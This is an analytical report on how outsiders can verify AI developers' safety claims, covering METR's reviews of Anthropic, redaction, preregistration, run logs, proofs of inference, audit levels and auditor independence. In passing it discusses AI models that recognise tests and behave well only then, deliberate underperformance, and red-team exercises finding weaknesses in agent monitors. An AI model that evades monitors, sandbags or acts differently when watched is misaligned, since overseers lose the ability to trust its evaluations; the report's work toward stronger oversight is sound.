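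Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report let reviewers see how uncertain the company's estimate of the speed-up from AI was. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares it with the public version. In public, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public sentence may have accurately stated its best guess, but it left out the doubt that a reviewer would most want to know about when an estimate is so close to two.

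Outsiders can check little of METR's own conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the longer study published alongside the review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The unredacted figures don't settle the question. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these numbers alone, a reader could believe that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled. The redacted evidence might not settle the question either,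 because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

Anthropic's reason for not publishing the full report is better than ordinary commercial secrecy. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing a guide to moving faster would increase that danger. But this doesn't justify withholding the report from a regulator that can keep it confidential. The EU's AI Office, for instance, has the power to demand documents from developers, and Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should ask to see the full report.

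### Who controlled what was published

| Review | Main access | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one checklist interview | Review before publication | No changes |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 | Unpublished supplement, survey questions, written answers | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
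| October 2026 | Internal report only | Redaction and veto | No redactions; minor edits after feedback |
| November 2026 | Private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed from the accompanying study |

A company that can veto reviews could allow only favourable ones to appear, whatever the reviewers found, which would be another case of selective reporting. METR had some protection against this in March and May, because Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared. METR was also free to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. The May review is evidence that Anthropic didn't use its veto to suppress criticism, although that review was easier to accept because METR agreed that the risk was very low. METR said it wanted future terms to allow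 only redactions, and its summary of the November terms mentions no veto.

Redaction has been the more important limit. Anthropic (2025) removed text from its report that could help people misuse models or was commercially sensitive, but let METR read all of it. METR judged those redactions reasonable. Only the details about computing power and the differences between models mattered to its assessment, and at its suggestion Anthropic described in general terms what it had withheld. In March, METR found that five redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, but in November the redactions covered most of what had persuaded it. Readers of the November study therefore have to trust METR on much of the reasoning, whereas anyone reading the May review can see that a survey whose lowest answer is "less than 50%" can't establish a very low risk.

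### Reviews across several companies

A review of one company's report on one model misses whatever that company or its competitors chose not to write about. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) described a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public report on the industry. METR would use its own tests of the most advanced models, real-world evidence and information requested from the companies. The resulting Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered four companies. Because METR builds the argument itself, a developer can't limit the question to risks it has already prepared an answer for. METR still depends on the developers for information about models that outsiders can't use.

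A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher found weaknesses but concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat, according to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR and the research group Redwood Research carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October 2026 and also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. These exercises produced evidence that didn't come from the developer's own tests. They could also show whether the controls a company describes work in practice, which the reviewers of DeepMind's case had to leave open.

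### Could a developer have gamed these reviews?

In its first review, METR acknowledged that it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process. The later record supports that warning. Anthropic itself reported the correction about training pressure, the flaw in the concealment experiment, the missing survey answer and the fourth incident. METR's questions and requests prompted at least some of these disclosures, but each depended on Anthropic being willing to look for problems and report them. The reviews are good evidence that outside scrutiny catches honest mistakes, but they contain no example of METR catching a lie.

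Several of those admissions weakened Anthropic's case, so a reviewer can reasonably judge the company less likely to misreport. But a company that discloses small embarrassments may still withhold a large one.

The assurance checklist makes lying riskier because it puts the company's answers in writing. METR asked Anthropic to show the answers to its employees, which would increase the number of people able to contradict a false one. Interviews add to the risk by an amount that depends on how many METR holds and how many people know the truth. If one in ten of the relevant employees knows that an answer is false and would say so if asked, one interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 10% chance of exposing it, and fifteen interviews have a 79% chance. If only two people out of 200 know, fifteen interviews have about a 14% chance of reaching either. Real interviewees are not a random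 sample. In 2025 Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, although METR could also approach other employees privately.

By November 2026 a developer would have found METR much harder to fool. Deceiving reviewers who work in the building for eleven weeks, talk to employees and compare several sets of internal data takes more people than writing a misleading answer. But the chat company could still leave four bad test sets out of the folders it shared with the reviewers, and METR could not ask for them without knowing they existed.

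## What further evidence would answer the doubt?

The chat company could hide four bad sets of requests because nobody outside knew it had planned to run them. If it had to announce every test in advance, outsiders could see when a result was missing. That would help catch selective reporting but not an invented score or a substituted model, so a reviewer has to choose evidence that addresses the particular doubt.

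### Announcing tests before running them

Preregistration means filing the question, the method, the scoring rules and the pass mark before seeing any results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires a developer to state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

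The chat company can't publish its 2,000 requests because they are hazardous, but it can file a hash of them, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the requests, and it will no longer match if the company later changes even one word. Filing it takes almost no effort.

A company can undermine preregistration by trying the test privately first. This is difficult with a drug trial, which needs hospitals and patients. The chat company could run five sets overnight, register one it had passed, and then pass it again officially the next morning. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers report how many prompts they explored and which models they tried before registering. Trying fifteen prompts may not be wrong, but readers need to know about it because the researcher may have chosen the final prompt for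 giving the expected answer.

That template depends on honest answers. Under a stricter rule, the company would register only its method and pass mark, and an auditor would then draw the 2,000 requests at random from a much larger pool. The company could no longer pick a set it knew to be clean, but it could still train the model on the whole pool.

Preregistration is not yet normal practice in AI. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it, and that researchers in other fields recommend it even though it can lengthen projects and add stress. Reuel and colleagues' evaluation cards include a check for a public, timestamped plan.

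A complete log of runs would cover the private trials as well. The testing software would write an entry whenever a run began, recording the model version, the test and the time. If each entry contained a hash of the previous one, and the auditor held a copy of the latest hash, the auditor could detect whether the company had deleted a run. The log would cost little to build, but staff could still run a test outside the logged software, for example through the product itself, where 2,000 extra requests would be hard to notice among a million a day.

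Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, or tracking how a company uses its computing power. This is better suited to finding a large undisclosed training run than an undisclosed run of a few test questions, and they expect only the most demanding kind of audit to detect small jobs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, devices that copy the traffic between computers, so that the record wouldn't depend on the company's own software. Checkers would examine random samples of records that the company had committed to beforehand. This would answer the doubt about missing runs much better than a company log, but it would require new equipment in the company's data centres.

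### Repeating tests and checking raw records

An auditor who reruns the company's test can catch scoring errors and invented numbers, but not selective reporting. Detecting selective reporting takes a held-out test, which the developer has not seen and could not have trained the model for. AISI and METR have both run their own tests on companies' models, so the method is well established, although the tests vary in quality.

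A held-out test can lose its value the first time an auditor uses it, because the questions pass through the company's computers, where staff could save them and use them to train the next model. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test.

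Secure hardware would make that promise easier to enforce. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the computer's operator can't look into. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside one, so the auditor can confirm the result without exposing the model or the test data. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried a similar arrangement with software from OpenMined, a privacy technology group, but only on small models not in production.

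Auditors can also read a random sample of the company's raw records, meaning the actual requests, answers and scores. If someone has altered 1% of a large set of records, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered record, because the chance that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The auditor must also recognise an altered record when it appears in the sample. If the auditor spots only half of the altered records sampled, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 78%. If the auditor spots one in ten, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 records to bring it back to 95%.

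Sampling also works badly when a single record matters. If the chat model gave one usable answer in 2,000 and staff rescored it as a refusal, a sample of 300 random records would have a 15% chance of including it. The auditor would have to read 1,900 of the 2,000 to reach 95%. For a claim about rare failures, it makes more sense for a second scorer to check every record, perhaps with an AI model doing the first pass.

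If the company changed a score but left the answer intact, the auditor can detect the change by rescoring the answer. If the company replaced a dangerous answer with an ordinary refusal, the record will look genuine, and the auditor needs a hash saved when the model produced the original answer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) goes further and has the provider save hashes of intermediate values from the model's calculation. A customer can then recompute selected parts in secure hardware, and a different model or an invented answer should produce a mismatch. None of these checks helps with a record that the company never handed over.

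### How much a second check can add

If the probability of misreporting is 5%, a clean report's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20. Suppose an auditor adds a check that an unsafe system passes 10% of the time, independently of whether the developer misreports. An unsafe system then gets through only if the developer misreports and the check misses the problem, which has a probability of 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. This raises the limit on the likelihood ratio from 20 to 200. A reviewer who started at even odds can reach 99.5% confidence instead of 95%, and one who started only 10% confident can reach 96% instead of 69%.

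The improvement depends on how independent the check is of the developer's evidence. If the auditor only rereads the developer's logs, whatever misled the developer or allowed it to mislead others is probably in the logs too. If this check misses 95% of the developer's misreports, the probability falls only from 5% to 4.75%, and the ceiling rises only from 20 to about 21.

A check must also address the right fault. Suppose the 5% consists of 2 percentage points for honest error, 2.5 for selective reporting and 0.5 for deceit. An exact repeat that catches nine in ten honest errors but nothing else leaves 3.2%, which gives a ceiling of about 31. A held-out test, run on a model the auditor can identify, could reduce all three parts.

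Two separate teams can still share a weakness, since a model that recognises tests may recognise both of theirs. If there is a 1% chance that an unsafe model would behave well for both teams for this reason, its probability of passing rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%, and the ceiling falls from 200 to about 67. A third team with similar tests would do little to raise it again.

### Proving which model gave the answer

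A company could give the auditor a more cautious model than the one it sells. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this risk "fairwashing". To rule it out, the company can first commit to a model by publishing a fingerprint of the model's weights. It must then show that both the test answers and the answers given to customers came from those weights.

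Secure hardware can do this with little loss of speed. The chip signs a statement of which software it ran, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. However, the auditor has to trust the chipmaker. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that the secure mode didn't yet support work spread over several graphics chips, which large models require, although NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would.

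A cryptographic proof avoids reliance on the chipmaker. The provider publishes a mathematical certificate with each answer, which anyone can use to check that the answer came from the model the provider committed to. Such proofs used to be impractically slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier system that took close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

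Methods for proving a model's answers improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove that an answer came from a model with 400 billion parameters while keeping the weights secret. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, or word pieces, and by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser criterion.

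Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply from models with about 30 billion parameters. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Proving every customer conversation would be expensive, but an auditor needs far fewer proofs. Proving 2,000 test answers of that length would cost about $128. But Sable doesn't hide the weights. About 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Solberg recommends it for auditing models whose weights are already public.

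Both systems also require a change to the product. Their proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds differently on different machine set-ups. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at only 86% of positions. The company would have to sell that version, or the proof would describe a model that customers don't use.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to produce proofs for answers from the model exactly as the company runs it, by checking random parts of the calculation. By default, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong on every reply and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% would make a proof about 6.6 times as expensive. This would expose a company that switched to an entirely different model, but not one that made small changes. Anchuri and colleagues also check random parts,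 and their proofs take milliseconds. But their security argument covers only substitute models that behave very differently, so a copy of the chat model with a little extra refusal training might go undetected.

An auditor can also compare the statistical patterns in two models' answers, without cryptography. Brundage and colleagues consider this method promising. However, they say researchers don't yet know its limits and have hardly studied whether it would reveal a change to the model's instructions or filters. In the chat example, the filter matters as much as the model, so proving the weights match would leave part of the product unverified.

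Proof that the product tested was the product sold would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the cars that passed the laboratory test were the same cars that polluted on the road. Likewise, an AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would have the same fingerprint during testing and in use.

### What people and incidents can reveal

Some facts never reach the files an auditor sees. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that they primarily need access to people. An employee can explain which documents matter and mention a test nobody wrote up. Interviews like METR's at Anthropic require little beyond staff time, but the auditor has to reach someone who knows the facts and is willing to talk.

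Whistleblower protection makes employees more willing to report material omissions, and Brundage and colleagues would add bounties for those who do. If only two people knew about the missing sets and a bounty raised each one's chance of reporting them from 10% to 50%, the chance that neither would report them would fall from 81% to 25%. A bounty could also attract mistaken or malicious reports, so the auditor would still have to verify each report.

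Incident records are useful because the company didn't design the incident. Customers, outside researchers or the victims of an attack may have their own account, which the auditor can compare with the company's. Data from real use has a similar advantage, since it includes requests that no tester thought of. An auditor could check how often customers trigger the chat model's filter and whether staff investigated. Both kinds of evidence mostly arrive after release, and neither is likely to reveal a weapon-maker who succeeded and kept quiet.

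Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. This partly solves the problem of interpreting a company's silence, because the auditor knows the company refused a specific request.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of evidence in four grades of audit. The table gives their estimates from January 2026, though they describe the costs as very uncertain.

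| Level | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 | Available now |
| AAL-2, several months | Some model internals; samples of logs; incident and computing records; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
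| AAL-3, several years | Full access to all models and logs; power to examine anything | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout; hardware inspections; unannounced visits; several separate teams | That no unknown method can defeat the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

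An AAL-1 auditor could run a held-out test on the chat model but would have to rely on the company's account of which tests it had run. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, check that the audited model was the one on sale, and read samples of the logs. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch companies that report only favourable results. That seems right if the other four sets are in the logs and the auditor samples that part, but a company that had deleted them could still avoid detection.

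AAL-3 should catch most concealment. But the paper that defines these levels says that someone who believes the company would exploit any chance to deceive shouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. That person would need AAL-4, which the paper compares to the verification of arms control treaties.

The paper gives three reasons why the top two levels aren't feasible yet. First, the auditor must know that nothing important is missing, and even a small act can have large consequences. An employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Second, the assurance must continue as the systems change, which requires monitoring tools that developers haven't built at this scale. Third, the records that would prove good conduct often contain the company's most valuable secrets or are hard to separate from them.

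FlashProve makes real progress on the third problem, since it can prove something about a very large model without revealing its weights. It does little for completeness, because a valid proof for one answer doesn't show what else the company ran. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were also conditional on significant investment beginning soon after January 2026.

A higher level won't help if the audit examines the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A thorough audit that covers only the chat model's answers in English could also be too narrow to help.

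### Evidence from inside the model and the company

More tests can't expose a model that recognises all of them, so some auditors will want to examine its internal calculations. Brundage and colleagues include this at AAL-2, where auditors look for deliberate underperformance, and more extensively at AAL-3. An auditor might check whether the model's internal activity changes when a request looks like a test. This is useful because a model may be less able to control its internal activity than its answers.

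The weight of evidence from a method for detecting secret misbehaviour depends on how reliably the method works, which an auditor can measure. The company would train several copies of the model to misbehave secretly, and the auditor would use the method to try to tell them from normal copies. Suppose it raises an alarm for 90% of the bad copies and 10% of the normal ones. A safe model is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one to raise no alarm, a likelihood ratio of 9. But planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that developed during ordinary training, so the true ratio could be much lower. For now, this evidence can support other checks but can't replace them. It also requires deep access to the model, and often the company's own tools and staff.

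Evidence about the company's processes can change the misreporting probability, although a tidy approval procedure is not direct evidence of whether the chat model will help a weapon-maker, as the Nimrod case showed. If decision records show that the safety team once delayed a profitable launch because of a bad result, the reviewer has reason to think that the company acts on bad results. The reviewer should raise the probability if the records show that managers repeatedly asked for new tests until one came out clean.

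Looking at the whole company also protects against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part but wrong about the overall risk. For example, the public chat model may be well controlled while a version for a particular customer or for internal use has weaker safeguards. A safety case that covers only the public version can then be accurate but still mislead readers about the company as a whole.

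### Liability and insurance

A company's willingness to lose money if it is wrong can be evidence too. Suppose the chat company would gain $200 million by hiding its bad results and has a 10% chance of being found out. It has a financial reason to be honest only if it would lose more than $2 billion when found out. A company that agreed to pay that much would give a reviewer some evidence that it believed its safety case. The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million, which is too small to provide much evidence of this kind.

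Such a promise shows only what the company believes. A company that has honestly misjudged its model will make the promise just as readily, so this evidence addresses deceit and selective reporting much better than error. It also fails for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Its shareholders lose the same amount whether the damage is ten or a hundred times the company's value.

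An insurer also has money at stake. Because it must pay for harm, it has a reason to investigate before it sets a price, and its only profit from the launch is the premium. If several insurers examined the chat model and offered cover at a low price, a regulator could treat that as an independent opinion. But an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so a low price may reflect a low limit more than a safe model.

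The market is also unsettled. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others sell specialised cover. They want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. They think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the very uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Insurers can price common accidents from past claims but have none for an AI-assisted weapon, so insurance would be weak evidence for the chat company's central claim.

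They also warn against offering companies broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit. That protection would remove a reason for companies to be honest, and the audit would do little to replace it.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

Companies can fairly object to the cost of all this, but the cost varies by measure. Registration, run logs and record checks are so cheap that cost is a poor reason to refuse them. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest companies covered by the state laws, which apply only above $500 million in revenue. Audits at higher levels would cost more, and a company might have to pay for several audits at once if countries don't accept each other's.

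Secrecy is a more serious concern. An auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another, and a leaked set of weights or biology questions could do real harm. Companies manage similar risks when one considers buying another by having a small "clean team" read the confidential files in a secure room and take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give it an advantage. AI auditors could work the same way, with different people seeing different parts of the material. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary. These methods don't remove the risk of a leak, but they give companies options between publishing everything and showing nobody.

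The objection about delay is strongest for deep reviews. Interviews and a study of how the company makes decisions can take months, and the company may release another model in that time. Brundage and colleagues propose a mix of periodic reviews and automated monitoring, under which a certificate would no longer be valid once the system changed significantly.

The more basic checks needn't delay a release much. An auditor can write held-out questions while the company is still training the model and run 2,000 of them in a day. Reading 300 records at five minutes each takes 25 hours of work, so a team of five could finish in a day. If the checks find a problem, the release will take longer, but because of the defect in the model rather than the audit.

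## Who can be trusted to do the checking?

Held-out tests, interviews and record checks are only as reliable as the people who carry them out. A second check that misses 10% of unsafe systems can raise the limit on the likelihood ratio from 20 to 200, but only if the auditor is honest. If there is a 20% chance that the auditor would approve whatever the company submits, the miss rate rises to 28% and the limit falls to about 71.

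The loss is greater if the company picks the auditor. An honest company might hire anyone, but one that means to deceive will look for an auditor who asks few questions. If it always finds one, the audit adds nothing when the company is deceptive, and the limit falls back to 20.

### How a checker comes to share the developer's bias

Payment gives an auditor a reason to be lenient even after the company has chosen it. An auditor with three clients that each pay $1 million could lose a third of its income by offending one of them. An auditor that takes no fee may still depend on the company for access, which the company can narrow, delay or end. If the company must also approve the report, it can approve only the favourable parts.

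Evaluators' career plans can also affect their independence. Few people know how to test an advanced model, and the companies that build such models are the obvious places to learn and pay the most afterwards. An evaluator who hopes to work for the chat company in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with its staff.

An audit can favour the client without anyone lying. The auditor has to decide whether an oddly worded protocol counts as usable help, whether a missing log is worth a second request, and whether a fault is "significant" or "minor". Leaning slightly towards the client in each decision can change the conclusion.

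### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these arrangements matter comes from a two-year field experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state already required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

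The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. Instead of letting these factories pick their own auditors, the researchers assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit. Other engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the same sites, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

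Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in their smoke), but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people.

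These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for an audit that the client buys. Even if every factory reported as over the limit really was over it, the old auditors must have passed at least 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. A clean report was therefore at most 1.1 times as likely from a compliant factory as from a violator, which makes it almost no evidence of compliance. Cutting the 88% pass rate by 80% would leave about 18% of violators with a clean report and raise the maximum ratio to nearly 6 to 1.

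Factories in the new system also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from a regulator that now received accurate reports. This part of the result depends on the regulator's power to punish, and most AI evaluators don't have the backing of a regulator with that power.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A legislature that copied only the cheapest reform might get much less of the benefit.

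### Few auditors and few clients

Random assignment is the hardest part to transfer, because it needs a pool of qualified auditors. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching each role on the development team, and that it can't audit the work of a role it lacks. If only three teams in the world could test the chat model for biological risk, and one employed someone who had recently left the company, only two would be eligible for the lottery. The lottery would still be worth holding, since its main purpose is to take the choice away from the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the necessary skills could subcontract or form consortia, which would enlarge the pool.

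Central payment is much easier to copy. A few companies could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and its trustees could hire the auditors. An auditor who offended the chat company would lose nothing, provided the company had no say over the trustees.

Back-checks are easier when there are few clients. Gujarat could recheck only a sample of audits, but the leading AI companies may commission so few full audits a year that a second team could recheck part of every one. That team might rescore 300 of the chat model's answers and run a few hundred new requests.

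A back-check needs something definite to measure. An engineer can take a second reading at the same chimney to see whether the first was right. A second team can likewise recount how many of 2,000 answers were usable, but no measurement can confirm that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low". For that judgement, the second team can only assess whether the first had enough evidence, and a regulator can't safely tie an auditor's pay to the second team's conclusion.

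### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different arrangement in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and let outsiders verify that they were doing so. Each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished products and how the company trains its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did.

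Six days later Anthropic named its first such partner, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly, although it said in the partnership announcement that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't yet exist.

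Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed in October. It announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. It also listed SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture as further evaluators, and mentioned early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Its requirements for evaluators include expertise, which covers knowledge of how tests can mislead, and independence, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

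Accenture does not fit that definition neatly. Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, which would be a small fraction of Accenture's revenue even if the firm received all of it. But the evaluators work for Faculty, where Anthropic could easily be the most important client. Accenture also relies on Claude for its own work, so it benefits from Claude's good reputation. Anthropic itself calls the arrangement second best. It may be a reasonable way to start, but it has the same payment structure as the old system in Gujarat.

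METR's terms are better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

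Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, think the problem is the auditors' position inside the company. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks end up criticising their friends. Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". They also object to the company's right to redact. Amodei ruled out cutting a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects commercial and political pressure to determine what counts as confidential.

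Chiodo also says auditors need access to people more than to documents. This is hard to reconcile with his objection, because the conversations that reveal an unreported test also turn staff into friends. Bank supervision, the precedent Amodei cites, has had the same problem. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found its staff too deferential to the banks they oversaw, even though they worked for a public body with legal powers that METR's staff don't have. The sensible response is to limit how long anyone stays embedded. The evaluator could replace its embedded staff every few months and have colleagues who have never been embedded with the developer write the conclusions.

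Anthropic's Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both were still asking for strict control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

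Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. A sceptic would worry more about approval of new firms' reports, because these firms have no reputation that would make people notice a missing report. Anthropic could correct a new firm's factual errors by commenting on a draft, without the power to block it. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

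Two of the security measures under discussion would have drawbacks. Having company employees watch the embedded team at work would discourage anyone from telling the team about a dropped test. Barring evaluators at one company from working at a second at the same time would protect trade secrets, but it would make an evaluator who charges fees depend on a single client, and nobody could directly compare how two companies handle the same risk.

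### Is METR independent enough?

Four days after Amodei's essay, the blogger SE Gyges published the most detailed attack on Amodei's example of an evaluator, METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, mainly because of personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

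Gyges also traces METR's funding. The foundation Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, paid for the organisation that METR later split off from. The foundation's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has since received $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the foundation expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

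The other objections concern capacity and power. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

METR's published policies address some of this. METR says it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the relevant report. The sentence about social ties that Gyges quotes is one such disclosure, and Gyges praises METR's candour.

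The donation rule, as METR states it, covers a company's employees but not its investors. The point about Coefficient Giving therefore still holds, but it is weak, because a donor two steps removed has far less influence over a finding than a client who pays for it. Neither side addresses the free model use carefully enough. An evaluator has to run the model to test it, and a regulator would also expect to do that for free. But METR says it also uses the free access for its general research and engineering, which is a benefit that a company could withdraw. METR could publish the value of that benefit and pay for any use its assessments don't need.

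Staff numbers matter less than Gyges suggests. A financial auditor doesn't reread every transaction, and six people with good access can check a lot by sampling. They can't watch everything that thousands of employees do, so the complaint is fair if anyone presents METR as a general supervisor. METR doesn't present itself that way, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* disclaims any intention of providing "meaningful oversight or accountability", although METR wrote that before it had staff inside Anthropic.

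METR's record is some evidence against capture. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and disclosed the November redactions at the top of its study. But friendship may matter most by keeping reviewers from thinking of certain questions, and readers can't tell from published criticism whether that happened. The Gujarat results suggest that the structure of an auditor's job matters more than the auditor's character. By that measure, METR has solved the problem of fees, but not the problems of how reviewers are selected and whether their access can be revoked.

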